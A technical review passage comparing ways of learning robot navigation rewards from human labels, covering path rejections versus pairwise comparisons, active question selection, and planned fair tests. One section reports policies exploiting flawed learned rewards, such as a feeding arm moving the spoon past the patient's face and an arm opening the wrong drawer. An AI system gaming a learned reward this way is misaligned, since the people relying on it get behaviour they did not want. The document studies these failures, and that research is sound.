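The number of parameters is a poor guide to how many labels a method needs. CREStE has roughly 280 to 420 reward parameters for every rejected path. In simulation, Zhou and Biyik trained networks with more than 4,000 parameters on 68 answers (8 initial and 60 later). Their method adjusts a network along only 200 directions, and they cite growing evidence that many tasks can be solved by adjusting a network along far fewer directions than it has parameters.

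Labelling time is a better common unit. CREStE's annotator worked for about two hours. If two people judged every pair in CHOP, they gave about 2.26 million answers. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At that speed, CHOP's labelling would have taken between 1,900 and 3,100 hours. In the CRED study, Tung and colleagues measured mental workload and ease of choosing, but not the time per answer.

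The table also shows how many labels each team used, which may be far more than the method needed. Finding the smallest sufficient number requires retraining with different numbers of labels and plotting the performance. CRED includes such a plot for simulation. CREStE's street trials compared only the full set of rejections with none. Zhang and colleagues write that one to five rejections per scene significantly improve the reward, but they don't compare one with five, or 60 scenes with 600. CHOP's main results also compare the full set of labels with none, so a small fraction of the labels might have been enough.

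### Marking the good and bad parts of a path

People can give more information about a path if they can reject just part of it. Cui and Niekum (2018) proposed a method called ARC in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*. The robot shows one path, and a person marks the points where it turns from good to bad or back again. Every step between two marks gets the same label. In their tests on simulated grids, eight-step paths needed two marks on average to label all eight steps.

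This would help with a weakness in CREStE's labels, where a rejection counts against the whole path. In the earlier worked example, the expert and the current policy drive 10 metres on pavement, and the rejected path covers 4 metres of pavement and 6 of road. With α = 0.5, training changes the weights for pavement and road in the direction (3, −3). If the person had marked only the road as bad, the update would be

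(10, 0) − [0.5 × (0, 6) + 0.5 × (10, 0)] = (5, −3)

The pressure against the road is the same, but the harmless 4 metres no longer count against pavement.

ARC learns from good and bad steps by estimating how well each move would turn out. For a guessed reward, Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the robot makes move a in state s and then behaves as well as possible. The chance that the person labels the move as good is

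P(good) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / sum over all moves b of exp(α Q(s, b))

and P(bad) = 1 − P(good). In this formula, α is the learner's confidence in the labels and has nothing to do with the α in CREStE. If four moves have Q values of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the best one has a 61% chance of a good label when α = 1 and an 85% chance when α = 2.

Because the probabilities for all moves add up to 1, the formula underestimates the chance of a good label when several moves are equally good. In an open square, the delivery robot might do equally well by passing a bench on the left or the right. The formula gives each move at most a 50% chance of a good label, although a sensible person would accept both.

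ARC chooses its path by expected information gain. It keeps a set of guessed rewards, plans the best path for each, and predicts how much a person's labels on that path would change its estimate of the reward. If a move is 99% likely to be good, a label of "bad" would change that estimate a great deal, but it adds little to the expected gain because it has only a 1% chance of happening. CRED later generated its pairs of paths from guessed rewards in much the same way.

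Cui and Niekum's definition of "bad" in ARC is stricter than CREStE's. They assume that the person labels only the best moves as good, so a safe but slightly slow detour is bad. CREStE's annotator rejects a path only for something objectionable, such as leaving a crossing. ARC's standard might be hard to apply on a street, because people would need to know the best route before they could approve any part of another.

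Cui and Niekum tested ARC in grids of 64 squares with up to 48 features, and in a simulated task of placing an object near two others. A program that knew the true reward did all the labelling. They compared ARC with random paths and with an older method that asks for the right move in the squares where the learner is least certain. In the grids, ARC did much better than random paths in the same number of rounds. The older method did better than ARC after 4 rounds, but by round 12 ARC nearly matched it, and did slightly better in grids with few features.

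ARC did better than both per unit of labelling effort. But Cui and Niekum assumed that marking a point on a path takes as much effort as showing one correct move, and a different assumption could reverse the result.

For example, suppose each of the four moves in a square is equally likely to be the right one. Showing the right move gives 2 bits of information, while labeling a move as good or bad gives 0.81 bits on average. Eight labels from two marks give at most 6.5 bits, or about 3.2 bits per mark. ARC would lose its advantage if marking a point took more than about 1.6 times as long as showing a move. This could easily happen, because the person has to look over the whole path before deciding where it goes wrong.

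In ReQueST, users label invented behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral. Each label gives up to 1.6 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two paths. "Unsafe" is also an absolute judgement, whereas "bad" in ARC only means that a better move was available. But the users were simulated, so the tests don't show how quickly people can label behaviour this way.

### Telling the robot what to change

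A person can also watch one path and describe how to improve it. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, measured how long people took to give this kind of feedback and how long they took to choose between two paths, with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The robot had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan on the stove, and a person might type "move farther from the stove".

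The method turns every path into a point in an abstract space and every sentence into an arrow. It learns both from pairs of paths, each with a sentence describing the difference, so that the arrow for "move faster" points from slower paths to faster ones. When a person comments on a path, the program adds the comment's arrow to the path's point to get the point for an imaginary improved path.

The method then turns the sentence into several comparisons and fits the reward to them with the Bradley-Terry model. The improved path should score higher than the one the person watched. It should also score higher than the paths that other sentences would have produced, because the person presumably mentioned the change that mattered most. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone. However, people may mention whatever is easiest to put into words, and then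 the second kind of comparison would teach the robot the wrong priorities.

Ten people gave 20 answers of each type. Half began with language and half with comparisons. After every five answers, they rated the path that the learned reward scored highest.

| | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Paths watched per answer | 1 | 2 |
| Average time per answer | 11.3% less | – |
| People who called it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
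| People who called it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| People who called it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The ratings were significantly higher with language over the 20 answers. Hirota and colleagues found that people spent longer watching two paths and deciding between similar ones than they did typing. But a person could have made nearly 18 comparisons in the time needed for 20 language answers, so most of the improvement must have come from what each answer contained.

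The sentences in this study described changes in three features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. If each feature can go up or down, there are six possible messages, so an answer can provide up to 2.6 bits, more than twice as much as a pairwise comparison.

The comparison favoured language partly because the same ten people had already used typed feedback in an earlier study with this robot, so they had more practice with it. The count of 20 answers also leaves out the 321 paths and 496 sentences that Hirota and colleagues collected to train the space of points and arrows, using features they had designed by hand. They acknowledge that the method can handle only comments about objects included in that training. A delivery robot, for example, would need training examples about kerbs, crossings and grass before its operator could give useful answers.

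A correction in words also doesn't show whether a path is acceptable. "Stay closer to the crossing" could refer to a path that runs onto the road or to one that is merely untidy. A rejection followed by a short reason would show both that the path is unacceptable and why, but the person would have to give two answers.

### Whether choosing the questions pays

A robot should need fewer labels if it asks well-chosen questions instead of random ones. Simulations often show this, but the evidence from real people is much weaker.

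Hirota and colleagues compared random paths with paths selected by information gain. Ten people each gave 20 language answers about each kind. Average survey scores were about 8% higher with the selected paths. Ratings of the learned behaviour were also higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. The test was unlikely to show a large difference because there were only 32 paths to choose from. If no path came up twice, a random set of 20 would share 12 or 13 paths, on average, with any other set of 20.

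Zhou and Biyik gave the program much more choice in their simulated tests, with 150,000 pairs per task. After each new answer, they measured how well the learned reward predicted the answers to 3,000 other questions, and they averaged this score over the whole run. The table gives the difference in average score between questions chosen by information gain and questions chosen at random, for five ways of tracking uncertainty about a network. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if choosing questions by information gain made no difference.

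| How the learner tracks uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Bell-curve approximation around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling only the network's last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Switching off random parts of the network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions clearly helped three of the five methods, but not Zhou and Biyik's. Their method was still among the best, scoring 0.05 higher than the five separate networks when questions were chosen for both. Even with random questions, it would have stayed about 0.04 ahead. How the reward was learned from answers therefore mattered more than which questions people answered.

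When Zhou and Biyik used existing labels from real people, choosing questions didn't beat selecting them at random for any of the five. They attribute this, too, to differences between the people, though they didn't test that explanation. A small example shows how such differences could cause this result.

Suppose half of the delivery company's annotators are careful and half are hurried, but the program models them as a single annotator who is equally likely to be either type. As in the earlier example, asking that annotator to choose between the crossing and the open road has an expected information gain of 0.72 bits. If a careful person answers first and picks the crossing, the probability of "careful" rises to 95%. If a hurried person then picks the road, it returns to 50%, and the expected gain from the same question is again 0.72 bits. The program could therefore keep asking this question,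 even though the two types of annotator will never agree on the answer. Choosing questions at random would at least cover other topics.

People's mistakes could have a similar effect. In the simulations, the answers came from the same Bradley-Terry model the learner used, and about 5% to 15% of them were wrong. Errors were rare when the difference in reward was large, so the program could rely on the answers when it predicted a large difference. If real people get 30% of questions wrong regardless of the predicted difference, the question about the crossing gives only about 0.12 bits instead of 0.72. The program would also be far too confident after each answer.

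The test may have hidden a benefit. The crowd had labelled its pairs in advance, so the program could choose only among those. The test answers also came from the crowd. If people split evenly on a question, the best possible prediction is 50% for each path, and no reward can score well on that question. A better reward could therefore score only slightly higher than a worse one.

One way to separate these causes would be to have one person answer all the questions, with some repeated. If choosing questions helped with one consistent person but not with a group, different preferences would be the likely explanation. If the person often answered repeated questions differently, mistakes would be a better explanation. Hirota and colleagues learned a separate reward for each person, which removes disagreement between people, but their pool of paths was too small for a clear conclusion.

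CRED's user study also doesn't show whether choosing questions works better than asking random ones. Its baseline generated random paths in random scenes, but then used information gain to pick the best pair. CRED's better result in navigation is therefore evidence for its way of creating scenes and paths. The study by Bıyık and colleagues had no random baseline.

Another test by Zhou and Biyik is the closest to CREStE's setup, which uses a robot with cameras. They trained an image network and a small reward network on 150 labelled pairs, froze the image network, and tracked uncertainty only in the reward network. On three simulated tasks, their method did about as well as separate networks. Choosing which questions to ask improved its average result, but the benefit varied between tasks. The rendered images of simulated robots are also much simpler than images of a street.

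### A fair test of rejections and comparisons

To find out which kind of label is more useful, researchers would need to have the same people label the same scenes both ways and use the same perception network for both rewards. CREStE's recordings would be a good starting point because each scene already has an expert's path and ten alternatives.

Suppose 20 people each spend an hour marking unwanted paths and an hour comparing pairs, with half of them starting on each task. No one sees the same scene in both tasks, but each scene appears in both tasks across the group. Each hour includes any time spent waiting for the next question. Waiting time matters if a program chooses the questions. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, the slowest method needed 13 hours of computing for a run of 60 questions, while their own needed 12 minutes.

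At CREStE's pace of about 12 seconds per scene, an hour of marking covers 300 scenes and 3,000 paths. If a comparison takes three to five seconds, an hour covers 720 to 1,200 pairs. In that hour, a person could compare two to four pairs of paths in each of the 300 scenes, or all 45 pairs in 16 to 26 scenes. Comparisons might do badly only because they were spread over too many or too few scenes, so a short pilot should settle this choice. The pilot should also measure the time per comparison, since the three-to-five-second figure comes from clips of simulated robots and games.

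The way scenes are chosen needs its own comparison. Half the scenes could be chosen at random and half could be those where the planned path strays from the expert's, with both kinds of label collected in each half. This would also test whether CREStE's rule for choosing scenes works better than random selection, which has not yet been tested.

Both rewards should also be trained the same way. They should start with the same demonstrations and learn through the Bradley-Terry model, with each rejection counted as a preference for the expert's path over the rejected one. If the rejections used CREStE's simpler objective and the comparisons used Bradley-Terry, a difference in the results could come from the objective instead of the labels. Another version should also learn from the paths marked acceptable. Training a separate reward for each person would keep different people's preferences from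 cancelling out.

Testing two more versions would show what the labels add. One would learn from demonstrations alone, and the other would treat all ten alternatives as bad without asking anyone to label them.

A test would also need to have the robots drive, because better predictions don't always lead to better behaviour. In Hirota and colleagues' simulations, rewards learned from comparisons got better at predicting choices between paths, but the path they ranked highest got worse. Zhou and Biyik found large differences in how well their rewards predicted answers, yet the policies trained on those rewards all performed similarly.

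Interventions are a good measure of driving, but they slightly favour robots trained on rejections. An operator takes over when something is unacceptable, which is close to the judgement CREStE's annotator makes. People should therefore also compare recordings of the finished drives, and neither they nor the operators should know which labels trained the robot.

The trials would need to be longer than CREStE's short routes, which gave about a kilometre of driving per method. Suppose one kind of label leads to 1.8 interventions per 100 metres and the other to 2.7. If interventions occur independently, each kind needs about 4.4 kilometres of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and more if interventions cluster at a few difficult kerbs. The driving should also cover rewards learned from several people's labels and several training runs, so that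 one unusually good network doesn't skew the result.

Repeating the training with the first 15, 30 and 60 minutes of each person's labels would show how many labels the robot needs. Rejections might do better at first because a person can review ten paths at a glance, but comparisons might catch up once the obvious mistakes are gone.

Scenes with a blocked pavement need separate results, because rejections can't show which of the bad paths there are worse. To test whether mixing the two kinds of label works better, another group could spend half an hour marking paths, then half an hour comparing only those they rejected.

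## When the learned reward differs from what people want

A learned reward can predict people's answers well and still make a robot behave badly. People judge only a small part of what the robot could do, and the robot then searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour nobody has judged.

### Learning the wrong cue

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) first studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 runs of an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. In each of the 52,326 possible pairs of recordings, a program marked the one with the higher true reward as better. They trained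 a neural network on these pairs to learn a reward, using the Bradley-Terry model, and then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps.

| Task | New pairs predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

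The learned rewards gave these poor policies higher scores than the good ones, so the rewards were at fault, not the policy training. In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both shrink until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling after that, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head. In Reacher, fast movement happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the arm learned to spin.

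Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved Reacher. It didn't help feeding, where the reward needed the misleading input.

Later studies report similar failures. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues had a simulated arm pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training. A reward learned from camera images predicted 83% of new comparisons correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 17% when they were swapped.

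CREStE's rejected paths rule out some of these confusions, because anything that is the same throughout a scene, such as rain or the time of day, can't explain why one path is better than another. In one test by Hwang and colleagues, the preferred recordings had a blue background and the others a grey one. After the backgrounds were swapped, the learned reward got 77% of the comparisons wrong. Two paths drawn on one image could not cause this mistake, because they share the same background.

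CHOP's comparisons have the same protection because both paths appear on one image. CREStE's alternatives also lie on both sides of the expert's path, which guards against the one-sided data that caused problems in the feeding task.

Cues that change along the path are harder to rule out. Suppose every kerb in the labelled scenes has a yellow line painted beside it. Each rejected path crosses one kerb edge and one yellow line, and the expert's path crosses neither. Both cues explain the rejections equally well, so training may split the penalty evenly between them. On a street without yellow lines, the penalty for dropping off the kerb would then be half what it should be. The robot would also avoid a good ramp if it had a yellow line across it.

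An acceptable path over a yellow line would separate the two cues. CREStE may well generate such a path, and the person may mark it as acceptable, but training doesn't use those marks. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a related problem in language models. Rewriting an answer to change one relevant quality can also change irrelevant ones, such as the use of bullet points. The paper proposes adding pairs labelled as ties, which teach the reward model to ignore those irrelevant differences. Labelling an acceptable path and the expert's path as a tie could teach a robot's reward model in the same way.

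Comparing paths within the same scene also helps only where the alternative paths go, which in CREStE is within about a metre of the expert's path. The scores of more distant ground still depend on how much it resembles ground nearer the path. In the street trials, training with rejected paths reduced interventions at new places at least as much as at familiar ones, which is some reassurance. But all the places were in Austin, so the trials can't show whether the reward relies on a cue that works throughout that city but fails elsewhere.

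### Optimising beyond the labels

A small error in the learned reward does more harm when the robot optimises that reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward can be accurate on average over the labelled comparisons while optimisation concentrates on the cases where it is too high. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the same warning, that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one.

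In the delivery robot example, the route over the crossing has a true reward of −3, and the straight route over the road has −12. Suppose the learned reward is right about the crossing but gives the road −2. If 1% of the paths in the test data go over the road, the average error is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which looks small. But the robot takes the road every time and gets 9 less true reward than it would over the crossing. If only 0.1% of the test paths go over the road, the average error falls to 0.01, but the robot still loses 9.

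A low enough average error guarantees the right choice here, but the threshold depends on how common road paths are in the data. To rank the road above the crossing, the learned reward has to be wrong by more than 9 across the two paths. If 1% of the data are road paths, an average error below 0.09 rules that out. If 0.1% are, the error has to be below 0.009. Labels therefore protect better against this mistake when they include many bad paths. CREStE produces such paths on purpose, and so does CHOP when it turns a recorded path towards a wall. Comparisons between only good drives would provide almost no check on the road's score.

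Luo and colleagues found that optimising a learned reward can make both success and a serious mistake more common. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a learned reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. At first, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

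The same thing happened on a real arm, with 120 attempts per method. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. Robometer would have seemed to work if judged by success rate alone.

This happened because most failures achieve little and score badly, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress. Many methods penalise a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger β means a stronger penalty. The table shows the effect with invented rewards.

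| Outcome | Learned reward | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.8 | 17% | 37% | 90% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.7 | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| No drawer | 0.1 | 69% | 37% | 0% |

With β = 0.5, the wrong drawer becomes more common even though the right one scores higher, because both replace attempts that score much lower. With a weaker penalty, the right drawer replaces the wrong one too. If the wrong drawer had scored slightly higher, it would have replaced the right one instead.

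Robometer's overall accuracy hid the problem, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend checking, before any training starts, which kinds of failure score above the attempts they could replace. In a second task, stacking cubes, this check flagged one of three arrangements. Training then raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise it in the other two. A team using CREStE could run a similar check on its rejected paths, grouped by what was wrong with them.

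CREStE is less exposed to this danger than most systems that learn from comparisons. On the street, its planner chooses among 31 short arcs, so the robot can't resort to behaviour as strange as spinning to collect reward. Its training also corrects the scores of paths that the current reward rates too highly, though only in scenes where an expert has driven.

Rewards learned from comparisons alone need new labels or some other correction as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as a language model changes, giving more weight to old comparisons that are more relevant to the language model's new behaviour. This improved results in summarising text and in chat, but it may not be enough for robots. Tien and colleagues added comparisons that included the policy's latest attempts across 50 rounds,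 and the policies still performed poorly. When they penalised the policy for leaving familiar situations, the results got worse.

### Misjudging how people compare paths

The usual form of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people prefer the path with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people pay more attention to how good the decisions were. Their example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

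Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, which is how much reward the robot gave up by not acting as well as possible. When actions have predictable results, this is

regret = V(start) − [rewards during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that the robot could still earn from a position. Suppose the delivery robot is 30 metres from its goal by the best route, and each metre has a reward of −0.1. One clip shows it driving 5 metres towards the ramp, and another shows it driving 5 metres the opposite way. Both clips have a total reward of −0.5, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip leaves 25 metres to go and has a regret of −3 − (−0.5 − 2.5) = 0. The second leaves 35 metres and has a regret of −3 − (−0.5 − 3.5) = 1. The regret model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first.

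Knox and colleagues tested both models on answers from people recruited online, who compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid of streets. The regret model predicted the answers better, and the rewards learned with it produced policies that matched people's interests better. They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to learn a reward that makes the right behaviour optimal, which isn't true of answers based on total reward. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. But if the reward for each step was −1, it becomes +1, and the robot gets more reward by never reaching its goal.

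*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) covers the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward. The algorithm then learns how much worse each step is than the best available step, and treats that as the reward. On the delivery robot's street, a step away from the ramp would get a low score even on good pavement. That does no harm while the ramp is open. If roadworks close it and the next ramp is in the other direction, the learned reward will still discourage the robot from going there, because the scores were based on the old route.

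CREStE largely avoids this problem. Its alternatives start and end at the same places as the expert's path, so V(start) and V(end) are the same for both. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, the difference in regret equals the difference in total reward. Comparisons between complete trips to the same goal have the same advantage. CHOP's comparisons don't, because its paths end in different places. The short clips used in much of reinforcement learning from human feedback are the most vulnerable to the problem, since both their starts and ends can differ.

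One way to reduce the mismatch is to change the preference model. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between total reward and regret, which assumes only that people understand how the robot they are watching would carry on, not that they know the best possible behaviour. Another way is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that people trained in either the total-reward or the regret model then followed it closely. The training didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because the session was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but not reliably for every model.

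### When the expert's path isn't the best one

CREStE assumes that the expert's path is at least as good as every alternative, but CHOP's annotators sometimes preferred another path to the recorded one. Seneviratne and colleagues explain that recordings made by remote control contain joystick noise, delays and the operator's own habits. Near-collisions fell by about half when navigation models imitated the paths people preferred rather than the recorded ones. CREStE's operators may have driven more carefully, but nobody has asked people to compare those operators' paths with the alternatives.

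The effect of a bad demonstration on CREStE's reward depends on what else is in the scene. Suppose the operator drifts off the pavement and covers 8 metres of pavement and 2 of grass, written (8, 2). The current policy stays on the pavement, with (10, 0). The person dislikes grass and rejects an alternative that crosses 3 metres of it, (7, 3). With equal weight on the rejected path and the policy, the update is

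(8, 2) − [0.5 × (7, 3) + 0.5 × (10, 0)] = (−0.5, 0.5)

The person rejected a path because of its grass, but training raises the reward for grass and lowers it for pavement. This happens because the demonstration has less grass than the rejected path but more than the average of that path's grass and the policy's.

| Grass on the rejected path | Change for pavement | Change for grass |
|---|---|---|
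| 3 m | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 m | 0 | 0 |
| 6 m | +1 | −1 |

In this scene, a rejection lowers the reward for grass only if the rejected path crosses more than 4 metres of it, twice the operator's 2 metres. A comparison doesn't have this requirement. If the person preferred the pavement path to the operator's, the update would be (10, 0) − (8, 2) = (2, −2), which correctly lowers the reward for grass.

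One mistake by the operator among hundreds of scenes probably does little harm. If it raises the reward for grass too far, the policy will start to cross grass in other scenes where the operator stayed on the pavement, and training on those scenes will lower the reward again. A habit is more serious because if the operator always cuts the same kind of corner, there are no good examples to counter the bad ones, and the robot will learn to cut those corners too.

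CREStE's way of choosing scenes could make this worse, because it also picks out the expert's mistakes. If the expert drove badly in 1% of the roughly 20,000 frames, and all of those frames went to the annotator, they would make up about 200 of the 600 labelled scenes.

The simplest remedy would be to show the annotator the expert's path among the alternatives without identifying it. If the annotator rejected it, training could use an acceptable alternative as the good example, or leave the scene out. The annotator would then mark eleven paths instead of ten.

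### Disagreement and mistakes

Two annotators may agree about which paths are better and still reject different ones. If one person rejects any path within a metre of a wall and another rejects only those within 30 centimetres, they will disagree about a path half a metre away. But when comparing any two paths, both will choose the one farther from the wall. Rejections are therefore more sensitive to how strict a person is. Comparisons are affected more when people value different things, such as a shorter route or a wider margin, because they will disagree even if they pay close attention.

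With several annotators, CREStE's current training would favour the strictest. If one annotator in ten rejects a path over grass and the other nine accept it, only the rejection affects the reward. A company could treat a path as rejected only if a majority reject it, or weight each rejection by the share of annotators who reject the path.

CHOP's pairs of annotators gave different answers about a fifth of the time. Tien and colleagues tested a much lower error rate by simulating a person whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model, with about 3% of the answers wrong. The learned reward predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect answers, but the policy trained on it performed far worse. Not all of CHOP's disagreements are errors, and its tests still showed clear improvements, so comparing the two studies only gives a reason not to rely on prediction accuracy.

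Another of their simulated people skipped every pair in which both paths were bad, which again led to high accuracy but a much worse policy. CHOP does something close to this when it leaves out "both bad" answers.

People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the paths. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. An annotator for a delivery company might reject every path over grass because they think robots should stay off lawns, even if they would walk across one themselves.

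### Labels without reasons

Neither a rejection nor a comparison includes a reason, so the learner has to work out from other scenes what mattered.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether it helps for people to give a short reason for their choice. Their method represents each path and each reason as a vector (a list of numbers), then splits the path's vector into a part in the same direction as the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it. In the stricter version, training requires the first part to account for the person's choice and the second part to contribute equally to the reward for both paths. If the reason is "the cube is larger", differences in colour should then stop affecting the reward.

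When the reward was learned from two tasks together, accuracy in the picking task after the colours were swapped was 71% with reasons and 17% without. With four tasks, in which the larger cube was red in some and blue in others, accuracy was 96% with reasons and 53% without. Stated reasons and more varied data each improved accuracy. However, a program produced all the choices and reasons, and real people may give vague or incomplete reasons.

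People may not need to explain every answer. In a version of the same task without camera images, giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy from 54% to 78%, close to the 82% reached with reasons for every pair. CREStE's annotator already used a fixed list of criteria, so recording a reason might take only a button press. If each press took three seconds, adding reasons to a quarter of the 1,200 to 1,800 rejections would take 15 to 23 minutes.

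FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, uses a person's words to determine what the reward depends on. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm carrying coffee, whose user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then adds distance from the laptop to the reward's features, generalises this to distance from all electronic devices, and removes features that don't matter, such as distance from a bowl. The robot learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations.

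If a robot generalises from a correction, the person doesn't have to correct the same kind of mistake for every object. In MIT's announcement, *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026), Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, explains that language models are trained on many accounts of people ruining phones and computers with liquid. A robot told about the laptop can therefore also avoid a nearby phone. If the delivery robot's operator complained about a kerb, a similar system might also make the robot avoid steps and open drains.

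The first tests of FLEX used simulated grids, where the worst possible path scored 0 and the best scored 1. When a task needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that could only remove them scored 0.83. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step scored 0.78, so dividing the work into steps improved the score.

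Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm in their own words, five times with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher for performance, for understanding what they meant and for avoiding unintended effects than they rated the method that only adds features. As in CRED's user study, the researchers told participants what to prefer. FLEX also learned the right rewards when the researchers combined these participants' corrections with demonstrations on a real arm.

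FLEX relies on the language model to predict correctly what people usually mean, so it has trouble with unusual personal preferences. It also uses a correction only to identify which features matter. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", and distance from the laptop is already on its list of features, the words "even further" have no effect on the weights. A rejection or a comparison could supply that missing information. FLEX would be difficult to use with CREStE, though, because CREStE's map has no named features to edit. Hwang and colleagues' method might fit better, since it works with learned numbers instead of a list.

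### What CREStE's reward leaves out

Some failures occur because the reward lacks relevant information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CREStE evaluates each scene using only what the robot observes at that moment. A robot that has just backed out of a dead end may drive in again because the pavement still looks like a good route. The same limit makes pedestrians hard to handle, because the best path depends on where they are going as well as where they are.

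More labels of the same kind won't solve this. Suppose a person is standing near the crossing in two scenes but is about to step onto it in only one. An annotator might see this from the way the person is leaning and reject the path over the crossing only in that scene. If the reward network's map looks the same in both scenes, the labels seem to contradict each other.

Tien and colleagues measured how much harm missing information can do in their feeding task. When the reward network's input included everything that affected the preferences, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the input left out what had happened to the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth after spilling the food. A policy with the same limited input succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the policy could do the task without the missing information,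 and the failures came from the learned reward.

Pairwise comparisons have the same weakness if people and the reward network get only still images, as in CHOP. Short clips would show which way a pedestrian is walking. People could reject paths drawn on a clip as easily as they could compare them, but the reward network would also need sensor data from several moments.

The other limit Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is that they chose by hand to weight staying on good ground ten times as heavily as reaching the goal. For example, the planner might add 10 times an arc's average ground cost to the distance in metres from the end of the arc to the target. This weighting matters most when the robot's phone gives an inaccurate position.

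| Arc | Ground cost | Distance to target, good position | Total | Distance to target, poor position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the pavement | 0.1 | 1 m | 2 | 4.5 m | 5.5 |
| Over the grass | 0.4 | 4 m | 8 | 1 m | 5 |

When the position is accurate, the robot stays on the pavement. An error of a few metres puts the target over the grass, and the robot follows it there, even though the reward scores both surfaces correctly. Doubling the reward's weight on the ground surface would keep the robot on the pavement, with totals of 6.5 and 9. But the robot might then fail to cross a short rough patch when that was the only way forward.

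Rejected paths can't teach the robot this balance, because every alternative in a scene ends at the expert's goal. Comparing paths that make different amounts of progress could teach it if the reward took the goal as an input, but CHOP's reward doesn't. Zhang and colleagues note that the right balance also changes over time, as the position and the target become more or less reliable. CREStE keeps the balance fixed throughout a drive.
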